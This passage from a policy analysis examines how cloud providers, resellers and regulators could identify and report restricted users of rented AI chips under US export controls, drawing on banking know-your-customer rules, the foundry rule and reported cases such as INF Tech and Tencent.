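The benefits are harder to measure. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that a median of 4 percent of their reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Its members would benefit from lighter reporting duties, and its figure leaves out investigators who search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The GAO surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That shows investigators find the reports useful, but not how many crimes they would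 have missed without them.

Strict duties can also lead banks to drop customers. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of cross-border payments grew. The causes included compliance costs, low profits and mergers. Cloud companies that had to answer for their resellers' customers might likewise close the accounts of small foreign resellers, most of whose customers do nothing wrong.

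## What each firm can know about the user

A cloud company that had to answer for its resellers' customers, as banks do for some of theirs, would need information it may never collect. Each firm in the chain keeps records mostly to send invoices and keep machines running. In the hypothetical chain, the missing fact is that the Singapore reseller's client, a start-up with 400 B200 chips, has a Chinese parent.

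### Shipments, racks and power

The supplier's paperwork lists the buyer, delivery address, chip model and quantity, but nothing about renters. Heim and Egan (2023) write in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment submitted to BIS, that a chip seller controls only the first sale, while a cloud provider can measure each customer's use and cut it off at any time.

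The landlord can count the racks and meter the electricity. An eight-chip B200 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts at full load, so the cloud company's 1,000 chips, in 125 servers, could draw about 1.8 megawatts. Servers use much more power when they are working than when they are idle. With a meter on each rack, the landlord could notice that 50 servers had run at full load for six weeks, but could not tell whether one renter was using all 50.

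European officials already collect some of this information. Heim and colleagues note that EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and their incoming and outgoing data traffic. The Japanese site would be well over that threshold if it were in the EU. The figures would help officials find a large cluster, but they describe the whole site, not the people who rent time there.

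### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies know much more. Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They then assessed what providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Do providers have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, login addresses | Yes | Much of it |
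| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Customer's code and data | Normally not | Providers usually cannot inspect it |

The last two columns are the researchers' judgments, not test results. They suggest that a cloud company's information is most reliable on how much a customer uses and least reliable on who the customer is.

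The start-up's 400 chips amount to 288,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The cloud company knows this figure precisely because it charges the reseller $2 per chip-hour. It can also estimate how much computing the start-up did, a practice Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. At peak speed, the chips could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ eight-bit operations in the month. If counters on the chips showed that they ran at 40 percent of that speed, the estimate would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴. Either number is an upper limit for any single training run, since the start-up may have divided the month among several jobs.

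The cloud company doesn't have the start-up's name, but it may have clues to the start-up's location. The reseller holds the account, but the start-up's engineers log in to the cloud company's machines, and providers commonly record the internet address, time zone and device language of people who log in. If most logins come from Shanghai, the cloud company has evidence that its Singapore reseller is serving someone in China. BIS could use those logs as evidence of "knowledge" against a company that ignored them. The logs wouldn't show a link to Shanghai if the engineers worked in Singapore, or if they hid their location with a virtual private network, which routes a user's traffic through another location.

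The reseller has the missing name. It also knows who negotiated the contract and which bank account pays the invoices, and either could point to the Chinese parent. It may know little about what the chips are used for, because the cloud company runs them. An API platform may learn a buyer's employer or project from the prompts it receives, while the cloud company supplying the chips sees only that the platform's 100 chips are busy.

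Heim and colleagues consider identity checks feasible for customers that rent very large amounts of compute, because there are few such customers. They suggest the enhanced checks that banks use in risky cases, such as commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners. Such a check would be expensive to run on a customer with 400 chips, and the cloud company could not order one on a start-up it did not know about.

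### Telling training from other work

Customers often say what they want the compute for, and a cloud company may want to check. Heim and colleagues call this check workload classification, where a workload is a computing task such as a training run. They distinguish four stages in a model's life: design experiments, the main training run, enhancement such as fine-tuning, and deployment, when the finished model answers users.

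The simplest method uses only the customer's order. A customer that rents tens of thousands of linked chips for months is probably training a large model. More precise methods use signals from the machines. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, send traffic between servers in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet.

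Suppose the start-up says it runs a customer-service chatbot. A chatbot's workload usually rises and falls with its users' day. If the start-up's servers run at the same load at 3 a.m. as at noon, exchange a lot of data with each other and send almost nothing to the internet, the cloud company has good reason to ask more questions.

The accuracy figures for such methods come from controlled experiments. In 2022 Weiss and colleagues trained software on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs that ran on AI chips. The software could sort jobs among ten model architectures, the basic designs of AI models, with 95 percent accuracy. Researchers who studied other kinds of high-performance computing reached similar accuracy, some with only power readings. Because the 95 percent figure measures how well the software recognised a model's design, it is only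 indirect evidence that a cloud company could tell training from deployment.

Conditions in a commercial data centre would also be harder. According to Heim and colleagues, the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the jobs were probably more alike than real customers' jobs. The experiments predate the B200 chip, and the signals are likely to change as developers adopt new chips, model designs and training methods.

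Even software that is 95 percent accurate could produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training runs it must report. The software would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 50 others, so about five in six flags would be wrong. If the company first excluded customers whose clusters were too small for a reportable run, leaving 20 jobs, it could expect at most one false alarm. Heim and colleagues propose a similar sequence, in which the provider would list the hardware setups large enough to matter, ask the customers using them what they are doing, check the answers against the signals and follow up on doubtful cases.

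A customer might try to disguise its work, for example by varying its load or generating pointless traffic. This would probably slow the work, which would matter more to a start-up that pays by the hour than to a state-backed company.

Classification would do little to enforce the 2026 remote access rule, because the rule covers running a model as well as training one. It would matter for the rule's exclusion of commercial recommender systems, but that exclusion depends on what a system produces, which a cloud company can't reliably determine from power use or network traffic. Confidential computing may eventually help. Some chips have a protected area that can certify facts about the code running there without revealing the code, so a customer could prove one fact to its provider and keep the rest secret. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these methods for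 this purpose in commercial use.

### Adding up use that a customer divides

Bank customers sometimes break a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid triggering an automatic report. A compute customer can do the same. One account with 400 B200 chips provides 14.4 million aggregate TPP, which is over the 12 million limit in the 2026 remote access rule. If the customer splits the chips evenly between two accounts, each provides 7.2 million, which is under the limit.

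The rule counts the access that a data centre provides, not the size of an account, so opening a second account makes the legal total harder to see but does not by itself change it. Moving half the work to a separate data centre can change the total.

| How the start-up or its parent divides 400 chips | Total under the rule | Who could add up the halves |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts with the same reseller | 14.4 million | The reseller |
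| Accounts with two resellers that rent from the same cloud company at one site | 14.4 million | The cloud company, if both resellers name the start-up |
| Two subsidiaries of the Chinese parent, at one site | Probably 14.4 million | Anyone who knows both customers and their common parent |
| Two cloud companies in the same building | 14.4 million if the building is one data centre | Nobody in the ordinary course of business |
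| Two cloud companies at unlinked sites | 7.2 million at each | Nobody, but the rule does not require it |

If two resellers each rent 200 chips for the start-up, each may honestly believe its customer is under the limit. The cloud company knows it has supplied 400 chips but sees two different customers. In a shared building, the landlord deals with both cloud companies but doesn't know who their users are.

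A cloud company can partly protect itself without knowing the names of a reseller's customers. If it sees in its own billing records that a reseller rents no more than 333 B200 chips, none of that reseller's customers can exceed the threshold through that reseller alone. This does not help with the Singapore reseller, which rents 400, or when a customer uses several resellers. It also does not help if the law requires the cloud company to add together the usage of unrelated customers.

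Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the 2026 rule does not clearly resolve that last point. Subsidiaries of the same parent are an easier case because the rule is based on the ultimate parent, so an operator would be unwise to count them separately.

If operators must add up the computing power rented by unrelated customers, the threshold applies to the whole site. A data centre that rents 330 B200 chips to one Chinese company provides 11.9 million TPP. If a second, unrelated Chinese company rented four more, the total would pass 12 million and the operator would need a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects companies to need a reliable way to measure total TPP across all their customers, and advises them to document the method they use for linked sites. An operator that keeps a running total for all its restricted customers can apply either reading of the rule later.

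Adding up a customer's use across cloud companies is harder, because the companies compete and antitrust law may limit their sharing of customer data. Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 that providers share information about customers approaching a threshold. They proposed using private set intersection, in which two firms compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. A cloud company would learn which of its large customers were also large customers of a rival, but nothing about the rival's other customers.

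This would work for the start-up only if both lists contained the same name. Two subsidiaries with different names would not match unless each firm had also recorded the ultimate parent. The start-up would not appear on either list if both firms recorded only resellers. Heim and Egan also recommended that US cloud companies tell Commerce every six months how much compute each region had contracted for. These reports could reveal a sudden rise in small contracts from one country, which might be a sign of companies dividing their use, but they would not identify the companies.

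Splitting work over time creates a similar problem for rules that count a model's total training operations. A developer could do half a training run with one provider, then copy the unfinished model to another and complete the run there. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has computed. A customer with enough chips to finish a reportable run in a few months would stand out even if it left halfway through.

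### Reported cases

The best-documented case concerns INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and science. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2025. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold 32 GB200 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. The racks were installed that October. By National Law Review's figures, they total about 83 million aggregate TPP, nearly seven times the threshold that BIS set a year later.

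According to the Journal's sources, Indosat bought the racks after Aivres helped it secure INF Tech as a client. Representatives of INF's founder took part in the negotiations. Aivres, which made the servers, and Indosat, which owned them, therefore knew who the user would be, but neither had a general duty to tell BIS.

The companies defended the arrangement. INF said it did no research with military applications and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers, American or Chinese, faced the same rules. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. That statement is about the firms Nvidia supplies directly, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia knew about INF.

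PC Gamer also writes that the servers reached "Chinese shores", but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that a company in Jakarta operated them. Jakarta is much more likely, because both articles report that lawyers considered the arrangement legal, and sending the racks to China without a licence would have been illegal.

Whether the arrangement was lawful depends partly on how one reads the 2023 export rule. In December 2023, two months after BIS issued the rule, Heim and Egan told the agency that its controls did not stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips through cloud providers. Lawyers took a similar view two years later, and WilmerHale describes the law on such indirect access before November 2026 as "less settled". Under BIS's current interpretation, Aivres may have needed a licence if INF was to use more than half of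 the data centre's computing power, but the press accounts do not give the centre's total capacity. Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owned a third of Aivres's parent, below the 50 percent threshold of the later Affiliates Rule.

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had gained access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Osaka, Japan. Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved into AI data centres, operated the site, and the contract went through a third party. If the chips were B200s, even half of them would provide 270 million aggregate TPP. Renting them was not clearly unlawful at the time, for the same reasons as in the INF case, and BIS's 50 percent test raises the same doubt. This case is closer to the hypothetical chain because Datasection's direct customer was not the final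 user.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, rents out computing capacity. *Indonesia Masuk Daftar Penundaan Pengiriman Chip Nvidia, Apa Penyebabnya?*, a November 2026 report from the Indonesian news outlet JawaPos, describes US scrutiny of the company over suspected illegal diversion of advanced chips to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no sign of diversion. The diversion remains an allegation, but if it happened, it would have been unlawful regardless of the rules on renting, because the chips themselves would have gone to China.

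The other case involves China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned telecoms group. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions that Nvidia B300 chips had recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom used. The article does not name the seller or the operator, or give the number of chips, so we cannot judge whether anyone broke the law or who knew about the user.

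| Case | Firms in between | Chips reported | Lawful at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Aivres, Indosat | About 2,300 | Lawyers thought so, but BIS's later reading casts doubt |
| Tencent | Datasection and a third party | Most of about 15,000 | Not clearly unlawful, with the same doubt |
| Megaspeed | Megaspeed, for unnamed recipients | Number unclear | No, if the alleged diversion took place |
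| China Telecom | Not reported | B300s, number not reported | Cannot be judged |

The INF case is the strongest evidence that firms in a chain of sellers can know who the user is without a government being told. Two firms knew about INF before the machines arrived, so better checks would have added little. BIS would have learned of INF before delivery if the firms had been required to report what they knew. The Tencent report is weaker evidence because it does not establish when each firm learned who the user was.

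These cases can't show how often this happens. They came to light because the deals were large, the customers were newsworthy and people who knew about them talked to reporters. A company that rented 300 chips through two resellers under an unfamiliar name would probably attract no attention. The cases also overrepresent chains in which somebody knew the user, since journalists can hardly name a user nobody could identify, so they are a poor basis for assuming that resellers usually know their customers' parent companies.

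Suppliers have used cruder measures than identifying every user. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. That roughly matches BIS's 50 percent test, but it would not keep an operator below the 12 million TPP threshold. An operator with 2,000 B200 chips could meet Nvidia's requirement and still rent 980 of them to Chinese companies, which would provide about 35 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold.

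After the 2026 rule took effect, Nvidia went further and told manufacturing partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The halt would also affect a buyer in Singapore with no Chinese customers. All four countries are subject to the rule's new licence requirement, which may explain the halt better than doubts about particular renters.

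## Where to place the duty

In the INF Tech deal, a server maker and a telecoms company both knew who would use the chips, and neither had to tell BIS. A reporting duty could have closed that gap, but lawmakers would first have had to decide which firm must report. The table applies four possible answers to the hypothetical chain, in which a Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent rents 400 B200 chips in Japan through a Singapore reseller.

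| Design | Who tells BIS about the start-up | What the other firms do |
|---|---|---|
| The firm nearest the user reports | Singapore reseller | Nothing |
| The large cloud provider reports for everyone below it | US cloud company | The reseller answers the cloud company's questions |
| Each firm passes the identity up the chain | Chip supplier | Each firm forwards the name to its own supplier |
| Several firms share the duty until one reports | Reseller or cloud company | The other firm files nothing once it has proof of the report |

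BIS has not adopted any of these for people who rent compute. The 2026 remote access rule relies on licences and on the questions that suppliers ask.

### The firm nearest the user

The reseller signs the start-up's contract and sends its invoices, so it can ask about the start-up's owners when it quotes a price. *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, makes the economic argument that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose that checking the start-up's ownership costs the reseller $500 but costs the cloud company $3,000, because the cloud company must first get the details from the reseller. By this reasoning, if both firms were equally reliable, the duty should go to the reseller.

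But the reseller loses a customer if it reports honestly. At a margin of 60 cents per chip-hour, it earns $172,800 from the start-up in a 30-day month. If the reseller's owners withdraw the profit and leave $100,000 in the company, a fine on the company can collect at most that amount. Hiding the start-up for one month is then profitable, even if officials are certain to find out.

Reliability can therefore matter more than the price of a check. Suppose the reseller would report 60 percent of the users it should report, and the cloud company 95 percent. If each missed user causes $50,000 of harm, the expected cost per user is $20,500 with the reseller ($500 plus 40 percent of $50,000) and $5,500 with the cloud company ($3,000 plus 5 percent of $50,000). The reseller is the better choice only if a missed user causes less than about $7,100 of harm. These figures are invented, and the harm could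 be far greater from the uses BIS fears, such as weapons development.

A government could address the reseller's weak incentives by supervising it locally. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) goes further and suggests that AI developers report to their own national governments, which would share selected information with each other. US cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported. In the hypothetical chain, the start-up would report to Singapore's government, and no US agency would have to police a Singapore company.

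Allison and Triolo, who both work for firms that advise companies on technology policy, left open how governments should treat developers from countries outside the agreement. The start-up also has a reason to leave out its parent company, and the cloud company's confirmation would prove only that the start-up had filed something. The proposal works much better for honest developers that worry about sending their plans to Washington than for companies that use a Singapore address to get around export controls.

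### The large cloud provider

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, would put the duty on the firms that rent out the machines. Their scheme would apply to customers whose total computing reaches a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. The provider would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. It would cut off access for any customer that reached the threshold without being verified.

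The provider would identify the customer's directors, board members and beneficial owners, check the details against government registries and ask what the compute was for. It would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government, such as companies that were on a US trade blacklist, had unclear funding, or asked for far more compute than leading models need.

The main advantage of this design is that the firm with the duty can also cut off the customer. Few firms would need to comply, and many already have the staff for it. Allison and Triolo estimate that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held about two-thirds of the global IaaS market in 2024. Egan and Heim write that buyers of very large amounts of compute usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows who they are.

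That is less true when the buyer is a reseller. Egan and Heim mention resale in only one clause, which would have providers investigate "details of sublessors" where relevant. They do not specify what should happen if the reseller refuses to answer. i2Coalition's objection to the 2024 proposed cloud rule, that the firm with the duty may not have the information, applies here too.

A defender of the design can reply that the cloud company can require the information as a condition of supply. That is reasonable for a block of 400 chips but harder on a small reseller whose customers change every day. A cautious cloud company might drop that reseller, as banks have dropped some foreign banks.

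A duty on the largest American providers would have missed the firms in the reported cases, since Indosat, in the INF Tech deal, is Indonesian and Datasection, in the Tencent report, is Japanese. If the aim is export control, "large provider" has to mean a firm that runs many controlled chips, whatever its nationality or total size.

The threshold would also need to be lower. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. The start-up pays about $750,000 a month, so it would take more than five years to spend that much.

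Officials also need a way to tell whether a provider is doing its checks. Egan and Heim concede that the regulator would know less about the technology than the companies it regulates. They point to banking, where few firms filed the required reports between 1972 and 1985 because nobody enforced the law. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reporting. They recommend substantial penalties for deliberate violations, and suggest rewards for whistleblowers and spot checks on customers.

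### Reporting from the top: the foundry rule

BIS already places a similar duty near the top of the chip supply chain, on foundries, which make chips that other companies design. A letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) describes how TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. Sophgo passed them off as its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which had been under a US export ban since 2020. The diversion came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights found a TSMC-made part inside Huawei's AI processors.

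BIS (2025) responded in January 2025 with a rule that changed what a foundry may believe. The foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one is a restricted AI chip, which needs a licence for any destination. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside the restricted countries and attests that it has too few transistors to be an advanced AI chip.
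- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation.

The first lists contained 33 approved designers, including Nvidia and Apple, and 24 approved packaging companies. An authorised designer is a company that BIS has not yet approved, with headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that BIS considers lower-risk. It must have no parent in a restricted country and must agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

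Every quarter, the foundry reports each authorised designer's name, address and contact person, and the type and number of restricted chips it bought. It also sends a vetting form with questions such as these:

- Does the company lack a website?
- Does its telephone country code differ from that of its address?
- Do public records contradict what it claims about its business?
- Does any company in its corporate group have its headquarters in a restricted country?

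An unresolved "yes" is a warning sign, and the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead.

BIS chose foundries because only a few can make these chips, while many companies design and package them. It estimated that the changes would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or less than 14 minutes per submission. That seems low for a form that may require someone to trace a company's ownership, so the work probably takes longer. BIS must also process designers' applications for approval. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for applying to 31 December 2026, about eight months later than planned, partly to give the agency more time.

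According to the chairman's letter, TSMC and other foundries have followed the rule since it took effect, as far as the House Select Committee on China knows. This is evidence that a few large firms will comply, but not that their reports have caught anyone, and the chairman asks BIS in the letter whether it has found any diversion. He also worried that foundries might think the rule had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, where the worldwide licence requirement first appeared. The 2026 remote access rule contains its own version of the requirement. Holland & Knight warns that it will immediately disrupt designers from countries outside the favoured groups, notably Israel, unless BIS has already approved them.

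A foundry knows which process it used and can often count or confirm the transistors, so it doesn't have to rely on the designer's word. A cloud company can count chips, but it has no similar way to check who owns a reseller's customer. The foundry also reports only on the designer, its direct customer, not on whoever buys the finished chips.

The presumption could still work for compute. BIS could require a cloud company to presume that any reseller with more than 333 B200 chips is serving a restricted company until the reseller names its users. The Singapore reseller would then have to name the start-up or lose its chips, though it could still give a false name.

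### Passing the name up the chain

In a relay, each firm sends the user's identity to its supplier, much as banks pass on identities under the travel rule. Each firm questions only its own customers, and the chain can be any length. The 2026 remote access rule already includes part of a relay, because a data centre gives the results of its customer checks to its supplier, which gives them to BIS on request.

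A relay can lose information at every step. Suppose the start-up's name has to go from the reseller to the cloud company, the chip supplier, and finally BIS. If each firm passes on the name 90 percent of the time, it reaches BIS 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With a second reseller in the chain, that falls to 66 percent. For 90 percent of names to get through three firms, each firm would have to pass on about 96.5 percent.

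These illustrative figures assume that the relay loses names at random. In practice, a company that wants to hide its parent will look for the reseller least likely to forward its name, so the relay would be more likely to lose the names officials most want.

To stop the cloud company from poaching the start-up, the reseller could encrypt the start-up's details so that only BIS could read them, and the cloud company would forward the file. But then the cloud company could not spot a false name or notice that the same start-up was renting through another reseller.

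Firms would normally make a relay binding with flow-down clauses, which require the buyer to accept a duty and put the same duty in its contracts with its own buyers. BIS's January 2026 policy on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, similarly requires the recipient to screen remote users. However, BIS found that some foundries' contracts could prevent them from analysing a customer's confidential design files, so a new duty may require firms to renegotiate old confidentiality terms.

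A well-drafted clause can let a cloud company enforce terms against companies other than its direct customer. In Singapore, for example, a contract between the reseller and the start-up can give the cloud company the right to enforce some of the contract's terms, even though the cloud company did not sign it. The cloud company can also require arbitration, and courts in more than 170 countries must enforce most foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958.

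A contractual penalty is of little use against a buyer who cannot pay it. If a reseller promised to pay $1 million if it hid a user but has only $100,000, the cloud company will recover at most $100,000, and perhaps nothing if other creditors come first. If the last buyer is in China, a Chinese court may refuse enforcement on public-policy grounds, and the start-up may have finished its model long before the case ends. The most useful clauses are therefore those the cloud company can enforce without a court. It can take a deposit, verify the user before opening access, and suspend access to the chips if the reseller stops answering.

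### Binding several firms until one reports

US product-safety law offers a model for sharing the duty. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the manufacturer, distributor and retailer of a product must each tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a dangerous defect. A firm need not report if it actually knows that someone has already told the Commission enough.

The reseller and the cloud company could both be required to report each user. Suppose each reported 70 percent of users, independently of the other. Officials would then receive at least one report on 91 percent of users, since only 9 percent would be missed by both companies (0.3 × 0.3). They would receive two reports on 49 percent of users.

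When two firms share the duty to report, each may report less often because it expects the other to file. But if each firm's reporting rate fell from 70 to 50 percent, at least one would still report 75 percent of the time. A duty on a single firm that reports 70 percent of the time would work better only if each firm's rate under the shared duty fell below about 45 percent.

A second report adds little if both firms fail for the same reason. If the start-up gives the reseller a false name for its owner and the cloud company copies the reseller's record, both reports will be wrong. The firms therefore need different evidence, so the reseller could check ownership, for example, while the cloud company checks where people log in from.

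Deadlines and receipts could reduce complacency and prevent most duplicate reports. Suppose the reseller must report within 15 days and receives a reference number from BIS when it does. The cloud company must report within 30 days unless it has that number. It would then have a reason to make sure the reseller reports, and would normally file nothing itself. The cloud rule proposed in 2024 used the same two periods, but only the cloud company reported to Commerce.

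The reference number would also prevent double counting. If two firms each reported 400 chips for the start-up without a common number, an official could conclude that it had 800. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) raised a similar problem with the AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas, which no longer exist. It told BIS that the foundry rule would cause the same computing power to count repeatedly against a country's quota as unfinished chips moved between factories.

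The cloud company could fairly object to being penalised for not reporting a user it could not have known about. Lawmakers could limit its liability to cases where it knew about the user or accepted a reseller's refusal to answer, much as BIS presumes knowledge when a data centre will not answer its supplier. With that limit, the shared duty fits the INF case better than a duty on any single firm, since BIS would have remained uninformed only if both Aivres and Indosat had stayed silent.

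### Foreign privacy law

Any of these designs may require a firm in one country to send information about its customers to another country's government. Allison and Triolo compared the 2024 proposal to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that helps American courts obtain data held on servers abroad and that caused a backlash in France. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that US reporting plans raised privacy and trade-secret concerns and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo thought the criticism might partly reflect the influence of Mistral AI, a French developer with access to Macron. They also thought the rules could give EU privacy activists another reason to challenge data transfers to the United States.

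Egan and Heim answer a different privacy concern, since their scheme would let a provider rely on billing records without looking at a customer's code or data. But it could require the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of a company's owners, which are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 48 of the GDPR makes a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data unenforceable in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement, although a firm may sometimes have another legal ground for sending the data.

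The GDPR protects information about people, but generally not information about companies. A German reseller could therefore usually report that its customer is a particular company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shanghai. The 2026 remote access rule depends on where that headquarters is, so a duty meant only for export control could leave out the owners' home addresses and avoid much of the conflict. Trade secrets and confidentiality clauses would still be a problem. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so the start-up's parent could cite that law when refusing to answer.

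### Costs, and customers who leave

In their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan cited an estimate that financial firms in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to cost much less, because banks must check every customer, while very few developers train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost at least $350 million on rented chips, so a thorough identity check would add little to the cost.

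This reply is sound for the largest training runs and much weaker for export control. Renting the 334 B200 chips that cross the 12 million TPP threshold costs about $480,000 a month at $2 per chip per hour. That is around 700 times less than that training run, so many more customers can afford it. If a full ownership check cost $5,000, it would add about 1 percent to the first month's bill. For a customer that rents eight chips for a day, at $384, the same check would cost 13 times as much as the compute. A duty with no minimum size would drive out small customers, and probably the resellers that serve them.

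The Semiconductor Industry Association made a related argument for smaller cloud companies, telling BIS that the authorisations in the AI Diffusion Rule would concentrate the market in a few large providers and that burdensome rules would push foreign customers towards non-US suppliers. The association represents chip companies, which want to sell as many chips as possible. It was objecting to quotas and licences, which can stop a sale altogether, whereas a reporting duty only makes a sale slower and less private, but its warning about paperwork applies to both.

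Heim and Egan warn that US rules could drive customers abroad, and that American companies might even transfer ownership of their foreign data centres to foreign entities to escape the rules. They expect the move abroad to be limited at first, because customers often need machines nearby or must keep data in a particular country. For the longer term, they recommend an agreement with other countries that host many data centres, and stronger export controls if developers start to leave for less regulated places.

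How easily a customer can avoid being reported depends on what the duty is attached to. If it applies only to US cloud providers, as in the 2024 proposal, the start-up can rent the same Nvidia chips from a Japanese company and no one has to report it. If it applies to whoever runs controlled chips, as the licence duty in the 2026 remote access rule does, the start-up would have to change chips as well as providers. It could use Huawei's, for example, but would have to accept any loss of speed, any limits on supply and any need to rewrite its software.
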